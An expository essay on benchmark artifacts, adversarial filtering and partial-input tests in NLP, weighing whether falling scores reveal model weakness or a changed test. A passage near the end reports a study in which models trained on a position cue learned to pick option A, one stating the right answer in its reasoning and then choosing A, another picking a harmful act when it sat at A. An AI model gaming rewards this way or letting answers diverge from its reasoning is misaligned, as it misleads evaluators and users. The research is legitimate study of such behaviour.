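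The models' ranking may be unstable because filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models, or because the models are so close to guessing that their order is a matter of chance. On MultiNLI, the strongest filters left all the scores between about 35 and 45%, where a few answers can move a model many places.

More recent data suggest that luck explains most of the reordering. Li compared how models rank on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with how they rank on the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, whose makers removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. He included five of those eight models and 70 systems not derived from any of the eight. Of the 2,775 pairs, 261 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets with the same number of questions per subject. But many of these systems scored close to the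 25% expected from guessing. Among the 35 that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.

Li chose the 30% cut after seeing the results, and MMLU-Pro's makers also removed questions in a later review, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Still, it limits the changed-test view, because it shows that a filtered test can give much lower scores and still rank the models that are clearly above chance in nearly the same order. The exceptions Li established were models descended from Llama-2, and four of the eight models on the filtering panel were versions of Llama-2.

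### Items written to make a model fail

Some test makers ask people to write new items that a particular model gets wrong, instead of filtering existing ones. Phang and colleagues looked at two such datasets, Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. The writers of Adversarial NLI worked against BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. AdversarialQA is a set of questions about passages of text. Models trained on ordinary data did worse on both datasets than on the ordinary tests. About half of the models scored at chance on the first round of Adversarial NLI, and nearly all did on the later rounds, except the largest DeBERTa models.

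RoBERTa scored markedly below chance in those later rounds. A model with no relevant skill could do better by guessing, so lack of skill can't fully explain the score. The writers had been looking for items that RoBERTa gets wrong, which is enough to explain a low score. On AdversarialQA, almost all models remained well above chance, although questions written against stronger models were harder for all of them. The 18 models included only two that the writers had worked against, and Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this smaller study.

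They call their findings on filtering "mixed". The filtered sets are harder, and some reordering is to be expected when so many difficult items remain. Items on which people disagree can also be useful if researchers score models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. They advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

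### Harder does not mean more valid

Bowman and Dahl consider a benchmark valid if a clear lead on it is strong evidence of being better at the task. Its items must cover the full range of language the task involves, and it must have few enough artifacts that a system can't get close to human scores without the skill. They therefore agree with the other side that artifacts are a problem, but they object that adversarial filtering may fix the artifacts while reducing coverage. If the filter model handles some kind of sentence well, the filter can remove nearly all such sentences, even though the task needs them. For example, if the filter model is good at negation, the filtered test might contain hardly any negation, and a new model that ignored the word "not" would lose very few points.

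They conclude that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can outscore the model used for filtering just by making different mistakes, because the filtering removed the items that would have exposed them.

Le Bras and colleagues take a different view of coverage, arguing that large datasets are full of common, similar cases and that filtering shifts the weight to rare ones. In ImageNet, the filter kept a picture of a cocoon among the monarch butterflies, and it kept chickadees in unusual poses. The pictures it removed look much more alike. The point about variety is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a varied set of pictures can still fail to test a skill that the filter model already had.

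Filtering also doesn't guarantee that the cues are gone, because a test that is hard for the models used to filter it can still be full of cues for later ones. In HellaSwag, a popular test from 2019, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Its makers generated wrong endings with an early GPT model and used adversarial filtering to keep those that seemed plausible to the models of the time. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the text to be continued or replaced it with filler, and about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. From their breakdown, one model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, was right on about 84% of the questions with the text and 62% without it. Guessing would get 25%. They also used another model to label flaws in the questions, and it found implausible wrong endings in 85% of them.

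### Selection that nobody intended

Even a subset that nobody picked for difficulty can differ from the original. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, contains a well-known warning about this. The GPT-3 team was checking for leaked items, which the model might have seen in training, rather than for artifacts. They made a "clean" version of each benchmark by removing, roughly, every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, and most scores hardly changed.

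On PIQA, a test of everyday physical know-how, the procedure flagged 29% of the items, and the score without them was 3 points lower. By the identity, GPT-3 must have been about 10 points more accurate on the flagged items than on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar decrease, so the team suspected that the flagged items, which crowd workers may have copied from web pages, were easier rather than memorised. They couldn't prove it, so they marked the PIQA result as possibly contaminated.

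A word-puzzle task gave a clearer example because most of its flagged items were trivial, such as unscrambling "kayak" into "kayak". Removing them made the test harder, so scores fell for a reason unrelated to leaks.

More generally, the team cautioned that the clean subset might not come from the same distribution as the original. The resulting error could go either way. An easier clean subset could hide the benefit of memorisation, though the team thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) repeats the caveat for its own clean subsets. The caveat should apply even more to cleaning for artifacts, because many of the filters used there select items by how easily a model can predict them.

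An accidental selection effect can be large. Researchers built ImageNet-v2, a new test set, by following ImageNet's original procedure, and models scored 11.7 points lower on it than on the original. The researchers had tried to keep the two sets equally difficult by choosing the new pictures from a large pool and matching the sets on the share of annotators who accepted each picture as an example of its label.

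Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. A handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of a picture's acceptance rate, and the pool probably contained many poor pictures. A new picture with a high rate was therefore more likely to be a poor one that its few annotators had happened to accept. When the researchers showed each picture to 40 people, they accepted the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After the researchers corrected for the flaw, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained. The replication was not an attempt to remove cues, but about 8 points of the drop came from a selection step meant to make the two sets comparable.

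### How a hard test becomes a general verdict

A low score on a test of selected items is easy to misreport. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collects cases in which researchers made language models sound less capable than they were. Several involve Adversarial NLI, whose writers looked for items the models would fail. One paper cited its results as showing that language models ignore negation, and another as showing that numerical reasoning is difficult for them, without mentioning how the items were chosen. Bowman considers absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability. Even a careful person would score zero on a test made up only of items where their reasonable judgment differs from the majority's.

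He is a little easier on AFLite, because its weak classifiers let it avoid the worst of the zero-score problem. But he thinks it can still distort absolute scores by any amount, in ways unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure. He criticises Bender and colleagues for describing this kind of filtering as careful removal of spurious cues and then citing the results as evidence that language models understand nothing.

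Old results can also mislead people about current systems. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered items from SQuAD, a reading test, in a way that fooled the best models but not people. On one of their two altered sets, the best model they studied scored 39 out of 100, compared with 81 on the original. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered set and 89 on the original, but researchers went on citing the 2017 failure as if it described current systems. Bowman suggests that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He worries that people who see a system working well will stop listening to researchers who call it incapable, even when those researchers are right about its harms.

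Bowman also co-wrote the other two critical papers discussed here, with Dahl and with Phang, so the three are not independent opinions. But the same pattern appears elsewhere. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 school-level maths problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Models scored lower on the variants, and the paper became a well-known argument that language models lack genuine reasoning.

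Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found that the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8. Harder arithmetic therefore explains part of what looked like a failure of reasoning.

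*GSM-Symbolic* reports a significance test that found a significant difference for nearly all the models, and it plays down the value of further statistical analysis. That test treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact when comparing it with the scores on the variants. However, with only 100 original problems, a real change may not reach significance. For two of the eight models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than that the models were repeating patterns from training. The original claim may well be right about those two, but this doesn't establish it for language models in general.

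### What failing a harder test still shows

Those who trust the lower score can reasonably reply that the models' failures are real even if the test has changed. Le Bras and colleagues present their filtered datasets as upgraded benchmarks for this reason. People did clearly better than RoBERTa on the filtered SNLI items, so they could do something the model could not, whether or not the model had ever used a cue.

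Hard items also make it possible to compare good models with fewer items. Bowman and Dahl themselves want harder or much larger benchmarks, because easy items reveal little about the difference between two good models. They note that detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80 to 81%. A test that concentrates on what models get wrong can show progress that would be too small to detect on the full benchmark.

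Showing that models fail some items doesn't show that their original scores were inflated. A model that scored 90.8% on MultiNLI had already failed 9.2% of it. The filtered score doesn't measure how often such items come up in ordinary use, since their share of the test depends on the filter. It also doesn't show why a model fails them. The model may have depended on a cue that is now missing or misleading, or the items may require more knowledge or longer reasoning than the removed ones did.

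Some apparent model failures are errors in the benchmark. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks built from public sources, and attributed 148 of them to errors in the benchmark or its grading and only 4 to the models. After they excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 points, to between 84.8 and 94.6%. A filter that keeps the questions models are marked wrong on would have lowered scores instead, because it keeps a question with a wrong answer key whenever the models answer it correctly.

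## The view that it depends on what the test is meant to measure

A third view holds that whether a drop in scores reveals a weakness or a changed test depends on the test's target, which consists of the skill the score should reflect and the population of items on which the model should show it. On this view, nobody can settle the dispute without first specifying the target.

Model B from the earlier made-up example scores 90% on the removed items, 60% on the same items once their cue is neutralised, and 60% on the kept items. If B's future users ask questions with the same cue in the same proportions, B will be right 78% of the time, which matches its full benchmark score. If their questions lack the cue, B will be right 60% of the time, and the cleaned score is the better forecast. If the cue still works but only a fifth of their questions resemble the removed items, B will be right 66%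 of the time, which matches neither score. Even where 78% is an accurate forecast, it doesn't show that B has the skill, because 18 of those percentage points depend on the cue.

People can use this view to excuse any score. A benchmark's maker could present it as a test of vision and then, once someone shows that models pass it without seeing the images, redescribe it as a test of general knowledge. Knowing the standard size of a dishwasher is useful, but it doesn't support a claim about vision. The maker therefore has to fix the target before the scores come in, or at least choose one that matches what people have already claimed based on those scores.

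### Tasks in which no single word should give the answer

The strict rule of Gardner and colleagues, under which every label is equally likely given any one feature, sets a target for tests of language understanding. They call a task that obeys it a competency problem. With two labels, this means that for every feature *xᵢ*, such as the presence of a particular word,

*p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5

All the information about the answer then lies in how features combine.

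They don't claim that real film reviews look like this. In real reviews "amazing" usually goes with praise, and they accept that a system built to sort reviews should use that. But they call the same word "a red herring" in a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues take the balanced distribution as the target, so in their view the benchmark already departs from it as collected. The changed-test objection instead takes the full benchmark as the standard and treats the cleaned subset as the departure. Cleaning can bring the benchmark closer to the balanced distribution, although the kept items may still differ from the removed ones in difficulty or topic.

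They model the original departure as rejection sampling. An annotator draws an example from the balanced distribution. If the example combines "amazing" with a negative label, the annotator rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Out of 100 examples with the word, all 50 positive ones survive, and so do 50 × (1 − *r*) of the negative ones. The positive share among the survivors is

50 / (50 + 50 × (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

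In this model, the expected share is 1 / (2 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of negative examples the annotator rejects. The share is 50% if the annotator rejects none of them, 55.6% for a fifth, and 100% for all. Collecting more data by the same procedure doesn't help, because the expected share stays the same. Gardner and colleagues don't suggest that annotators think this way, only that the results resemble real data sets.

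More data does make the imbalance easier to detect. Their test compares *p̂*, the observed share of a label among the *n* occurrences of a word, with *p₀*, the share the rule requires:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) / *n*)

With two labels and a share of 55.6%, *z* is about 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily happen by chance, and about 11 after 10,000. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at once, so they needed a strict threshold, which works out to a *z* of about 5. A 55.6% share would cross it after roughly 2,000 occurrences.

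In SNLI, where *p₀* is one third because there are three labels, many words crossed the threshold. The strongest for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and "there" and "near" were among the strongest for entailment. A high *z* shows that an imbalance is real but doesn't measure its size. Someone who knew only the word in the example would guess right 55.6% of the time instead of 50%, so a benchmark can contain many statistically significant artifacts that each add little to a score.

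Models seem to pick up the weaker correlations. Gardner and colleagues trained a language model on SNLI and then gave it one-word inputs. On average, the model gave entailment a probability 14.7 points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for words weakly associated with it. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They warn that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

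Their rule also gives a reason to prefer editing to deletion. If nearly every example with "nobody" is a contradiction, a filter may remove almost all of them, so the test no longer covers the word. Editing can instead create examples that pair "nobody" with other answers. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they show that editing removes the imbalance if about half the edits change the correct answer. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the median rate of answer changes for a word was 43%, and most of the imbalances disappeared. Edits to a set of film reviews changed the correct answer every time, and the edited reviews were about as unbalanced as the originals.

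### What complete balance would throw away

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the reasoning about single words and argue that it can't stop there. They give a training set of four reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the rule. A model can still get all four examples right by memorising the word pairs, but it will then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Word pairs can therefore mislead a model just as single words can, so by the same reasoning they need balancing too. But balancing the pairs would mean labelling "very good" negative as often as positive, which leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky do not settle whether some intermediate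 degree of balance would remove every misleading correlation and still leave enough to learn from.

They also doubt that we should want a balanced data set. Writers leave most of the context unstated, so readers need sensible defaults. A reader asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was should have answered Joe Biden, even though the right answer would have been Donald Trump if the conversation was about 2019, or Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*. Another sensible default is that people are usually happy to receive a gift. Balancing the data set to remove such regularities would keep models from learning them.

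This objection is mainly about training data. Removing items from a test doesn't change what a finished model knows, such as who the president is, but the model no longer gets credit for that knowledge. That is a loss if answering ordinary, underspecified questions is part of what the test is meant to measure.

Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes. Real text links some professions with one gender, and they see good reason to keep models from learning this link, even though it would often improve predictions. So the distribution found in real use is not automatically the right target either, because people may not want a model to use every correlation that holds in the world.

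In a follow-up, *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that filtering training data hides subtle cues without removing them, so researchers should train on items full of cues and test on items where the cues fail. They sorted MultiNLI by how confidently a hypothesis-only model learned the right label. RoBERTa, trained on the full training set, scored 90.4% on the ordinary test and 79.7% on the test items hardest for the hypothesis-only model. When trained only on the items with usable cues, it scored 68.2% on those hard items. When trained on a random set of the same size, it still scored 79.7%.

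The first fall, of 10.7 points, could reflect either model weakness or a changed test. Harder test items can't explain the second, of 11.5 points, because the test items didn't change. But the cue-heavy training set also lacked the kind of example that the hard test contains. The score of 68.2% measures whether a model can learn a rule that works beyond the regularities of its training data, not how well the ordinary RoBERTa would do on ordinary text.

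### A predictive word and a word that matters

Eisenstein distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. A feature is uninformative if knowing it doesn't change the odds of any label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature wouldn't change the correct label. Counting how often the feature occurs with each label is enough to check the first property, but the second depends on what causes the label.

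A feature can help predict a label even if changing the feature would leave the label the same. To put numbers on his pizza example, suppose that 40% of restaurant reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is then positive 80% of the time, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would change neither the verdict nor a sound model's answer.

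A word can also affect the right answer without predicting it by itself. In the four reviews above, "not" appears once with each label, so on its own it carries no information about the label. But changing "not good" to "very good" reverses the right answer, and no one would say a model understood the review if its answer stayed the same.

Eisenstein also shows how easily the balance breaks. If people write "wasn't good" in negative reviews more often than "wasn't bad" in positive ones, then "wasn't" predicts a negative review even if annotators are careful. He would rather target features like "pizza", because their correlations are likely to change from one source of text to another, whereas the meanings of words are fairly stable.

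Negation is an awkward case because a model has to use negation words but should not decide on them alone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Negation words often score high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, if a premise describes a sum growing over time, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but a reader who couldn't see "not" couldn't tell.

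It is hard to test whether a model leans too heavily on such a cue, because an item with the same cue and a different answer must also differ in something else. Joshi and colleagues show this with another necessary cue, the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis. They tested RoBERTa on two sets of items with heavy overlap in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. It scored 56.2% on items from HANS and 93.6% on items from MultiNLI. The HANS items also require the model to handle constructions, such as the passive, that are rare in MultiNLI items of this kind. The model therefore mostly copes if the test is meant to measure how it handles overlapping wording in text like MultiNLI's, but it has a serious weakness if the test is meant to cover unfamiliar grammar.

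### "No" as the answer to a misconception

Whether a word is a fair cue to the right answer can depend on the benchmark. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that in natural language inference, negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. A model that relies on this correlation will therefore do worse on natural text.

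TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial. For example, the right answer to whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon is no. Namjoo and colleagues made a cleaned version that removes much of this pattern. They found that negation was the strongest of their six cues, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 62.5% without the count of negation words. They accept that a negative answer is "often semantically appropriate", but they think the wording of a general-purpose truthfulness test shouldn't give away so much.

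Whether the cue is fair depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the aim is to predict how often a model repeats falsehoods when people ask about popular misconceptions, a test that keeps this pattern gives a better forecast, because "no" will usually be right in real use too. The cue is unfair if the score is meant to show whether a model can tell true claims from false ones. The test then also needs surprising truths, such as the fact that bananas are slightly radioactive, which a model that denies anything that sounds like folklore would get wrong.

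Suppose a cleaning removes 40% of the pairs and a model's score falls from 80% to 70%. By the identity, it scored 95% on the removed pairs. For the first target, 80% is the better figure, and the drop comes largely from deleting ordinary misconceptions. For the second, 80% may be too high, but we can't tell by how much from the drop alone, because a model that knew the facts would also have said "no" to the removed questions. Its answers to questions about surprising truths, asked in the same style, would be better evidence. If it denied half of those truths, much of the 95% probably came from a habit of saying no. If it accepted nearly all of them, it probably knew the facts, and the drop is weak evidence about its knowledge.

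### A patient history that suggests the diagnosis

Medical questions often make one diagnosis likely before anyone looks at the image. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) describes how models asked what disease the right lung shows can answer "pneumonia" regardless of the image, because that is a frequent answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models answer from text alone on six sets of medical questions with images. Across 13 open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the image and full text, 54.0% without the image, and 43.8% with the image and answer options but no other question text. High scores without the image are common on medical benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is partly because medicine depends so much on statistics.

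Radiologists use such information too. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that clinical information generally makes radiologists more accurate. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992) had seven readers look for subtle injuries in 50 X-rays of limbs. The readers were right 72.3% of the time when they knew only roughly which part was injured, and 80.3% when they knew exactly where it hurt. But Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) found no significant difference for chest X-rays, and a wrong or suggestive history can mislead. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) found that radiologists reported more signs of disease on ambiguous but normal chest X-rays of children when the history suggested bronchiolitis.

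In one experiment in the review, Berbaum and colleagues (1994) had nine readers interpret 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score was 0.675 without the patient's history, 0.745 when they got it before looking at the X-ray, and 0.693 when they got it only afterwards, which was not a significant improvement over having no history. If the history merely supplied a likely answer, it should have helped about as much afterwards. Instead, it seems to have guided what the readers noticed in the image. So even where the text is legitimate evidence, a model that gives the same answer without the image is not using the text as these radiologists did.

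Wang and colleagues write that medical context has "no fixed validity status". An arrow on a scan may be useful in a workflow where someone has already marked the suspicious spot, but it spoils a test of whether a model can find the spot unaided. Including the patient's history is fair if the score is meant to describe an assistant that will receive the referral form along with the scan, but not if it is meant to describe how well the model reads the scan itself. A correct answer option that stands out by its length is unfair in both cases, because clinical practice has no answer options.

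Wang and colleagues also built a set of 1,000 questions, keeping 22.6% of the complete candidates from three benchmarks and repairing some. Accuracy on this set is 5.2% without the image, far below the 20% that guessing gets on one of its sources. Accuracy is 26.6% with the image, question text and options, slightly lower than the 28.5% with only the image and options. On the six original sets, adding the question text to the image and options had raised accuracy by 18.8 points.

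For someone choosing a hospital assistant, these questions represent patients whose histories are unhelpful or misleading. Such patients exist, but they are unlikely to be typical if histories generally help radiologists. A low score is therefore a warning about unusual cases, and the original sets may better reflect everyday accuracy if their histories resemble real ones. For someone testing image reading, the new set is a better measure, and much of the original 62.6% was not evidence of that skill. But the drop in score doesn't measure how much the original overstated the skill, because Wang and colleagues also considered difficulty when they chose the questions.

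QUADAS, a medical checklist for judging studies of diagnostic tests, could help decide which clues a benchmark should keep. *Evaluation of QUADAS* (Whiting, Weswood and colleagues, 2006) examined the checklist's reliability. One item, quoted in *Screening for Depression in the General Population*, concerns whether the people interpreting a test had the same clinical data as they would have in practice. By that standard, a benchmark for hospital assistants should keep the kind of note a referring doctor would write, even when it makes the diagnosis likely. It should leave out details that an exam writer added so that only one option fits.

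## Whether models given the whole question use the cue

The three views differ first on whether a model that sees the whole item uses the cues that a partial-input baseline finds. Deleting items can't settle this factual question because it doesn't change the model's answers.

Editing an item tests directly whether a model relies on a cue, because topic and difficulty stay roughly the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies an invariance test to language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. The test moves one cue within the record of the agent's run and changes nothing else, so the actual error stays where it was. The paper also measures the judges' accuracy, because a judge can depend on the cue without following it to its new position. Such a judge might instead pick a step that has neither the cue nor the error.

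In a sensitivity test, the cue stays the same but the right answer changes, so a model that relies on the cue will tend to repeat its old answer.

### Two failures from 2019

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) describes a well-known case of a model failing such a test. The model reads a claim and a reason and picks the unstated assumption, or warrant, that links them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% of the test items right, only 3 points below the average for people without training in the task.

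Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to choose the right warrant, so they looked for cues in the warrants. In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contains "not", and that warrant is right 61% of the time. In the test set, "not" points to the right warrant only 52% of the time, but other words also help predict the answer. When BERT trained on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by 4 points, and adding the claim instead raised it by 2. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71 and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's 77% score.

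That sum is weaker evidence than it looks because it uses the best runs. In the median run, adding the reason or the claim to the warrants lowered the score. Similar scores also don't mean that the model gets the same items right with and without the full argument. *Auditing Failure Attribution* notes that the difference between a model's accuracy and a partial-input predictor's equals the share of items only the model gets right minus the share only the predictor gets right. If BERT's successes with the full argument were independent of its successes with the warrants alone, these shares would be about 22% and 16%, and the scores would still be 77% with the full argument and 71% with the warrants alone.

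Their other experiment is much stronger. The wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim, so when they reversed the claim to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the wrong warrant became the right one. They tested BERT on the originals and the reversed copies together. Every warrant is then right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% and reached 53% at best.

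This can't be a selection effect, because no item left the test and the copies reuse the same reasons and warrants. If BERT still got about 70% of the originals right, it must have got about 30% of the copies right, which means it mostly chose the same warrant whatever the claim was. A model that understood the arguments but overlooked the reversal would do the same, but that wouldn't explain how BERT reached 71% without seeing any claim.

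HANS, the set of sentence pairs that Le Bras and colleagues used to test filtered training, comes from the same year. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it because they suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow three rules of thumb. The training data makes such rules attractive: 2,158 items fit the first rule in the table and only 261 contradict it. HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates. In half of them the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half the wrong one. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI itself. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy in percent was:

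| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that is... | A pair on which the rule fails | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| a continuous stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

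HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, against 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), and difficulty alone can't explain a model scoring 4% where guessing would score 50%. BERT was also capable of the task. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds to its training data, it scored 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI. When they left some kinds of pair out of the added data, the results were mixed. Without examples of passive premises whose hypothesis does follow, BERT got every such pair wrong, probably because it had learned a new rule of thumb, that nothing follows from a passive premise.

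HANS doesn't show how much of the 84% came from these rules. Joshi and colleagues' comparison suggests a model may rely on overlap mainly when it can't parse the sentence.

Later models fixed part of the problem. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on standard data sets. The best score was 98.9% on the HANS pairs that merely share words, but about 70% on the other two kinds. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality data set, did well on every part of HANS, although its ordinary accuracy was 78.3%. The choice of training data evidently matters a great deal here.

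### A cue planted in training

With an existing benchmark, researchers have to guess which cues a model has picked up. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) planted a cue themselves. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained language models on them by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct choices. In one version of the training data the correct option was always A, and in the other its position varied. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the positions shuffled.

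Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, scored about 67% after the varied training and chose A a third of the time. After the training in which A was always correct, it scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time. It would presumably have scored close to 99% on a test where A was always correct. The two tests would differ only in the order of the options, so nearly all of the fall in score between them would be an artifact effect.

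At least one model that followed the cue kept the skill. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the correct number in its written reasoning and then chose A anyway. The estimated rate was 66% of the questions when another language model judged the reasoning, and 19% under a stricter check that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. After the varied training, the estimates were 6% and zero. So even when a fall in score comes entirely from reliance on a cue, the lower score can understate what the model is able to work out.

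Models also didn't always rely on a perfect cue. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems, although they could have earned the same reward by choosing A without solving them. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B ended up choosing A 94% of the time.

In some models the habit of choosing A spread beyond maths. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 exam questions from MMLU. The biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80% of them, compared with 24 to 32% after varied training. They also asked each model 50 times about a choice between a harmful act and honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful act 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This result covers only one question and one model, but it is an unusually clean test of reliance because the wording stayed the same and only the position changed.

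No real benchmark has all its correct answers at A, and most cues are much weaker than this one. The experiment shows that models can learn a cue from entirely correct rewards, but not how often they do so from ordinary data.

### Rewriting the premise, reusing the options

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, directly tested whether models rely on cues in SNLI, the benchmark that started the dispute. They picked test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote each premise so that a different label was correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, one hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field, contradicts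 it. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

They edited 300 SNLI items this way, 50 for each possible change of label. A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of them wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with both sentences, got 73% right. The word-based classifier, which also saw both sentences, got only 16% right, so simple word patterns in the new premises didn't reveal the answer. On 300 items from a related task, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa scored about 75%.

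The title claims more than these numbers support. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, about 18 points higher than on the edited items. On the edited items, it got 90% right when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain extra details, and a model that had learned to associate such details with the neutral label would fail in this way. These items may also be harder because the model has to judge whether the premise supports every detail.

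Even if cues accounted for the whole 18-point fall, the fall would overstate how much they had contributed to the ordinary score, because the edit makes a helpful cue misleading rather than neutral. The fall therefore includes points lost because the cue now misleads the model, as well as points lost because it no longer helps. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models overcome the artifacts "in many, but not all, cases", and that a high partial-input score should be read as a warning sign.

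*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. Less reassuringly, it finds that some models given the full input still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data. Gupta and colleagues also found that a gap remains in stronger models. On SNLI items that people had rewritten to change the label, the best model scored 82.9%, 9.2 points below its score on the ordinary test.

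Language models can often beat guessing on multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer options. To test whether this inflates their rankings, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched 7,611 common-sense questions for pairs in which each question's correct answer closely matches a wrong option of the other. They then gave both questions the pair's two correct answers as options, so they didn't have to write anything new. For example, if one question's answer is "the sun" and the other's is "the rain", both questions now offer the sun and the rain. A model that ignores the question can do no better than 50% over the pair. Because both options were originally correct answers, there should also be no difference in style between an option written to be right and one written to be wrong.

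Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 language models on 820 such questions and compared the models' ranking with their ranking on the original questions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. At these values, only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. The researchers conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to cues in the options.

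That conclusion is sound, but it concerns only the models' ranks. If all 12 models relied on the options to a similar degree, every score could be inflated without changing the order. The order could also stay the same if the better models relied on the options more, because the higher-ranked models tended to score higher from the options alone. Comparing scores on the new and original questions can't show whether the models relied on the options, because the new questions have two options and the originals have up to eight, which changes how often a guess succeeds. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the models "do not exhibit reliance" on the options.

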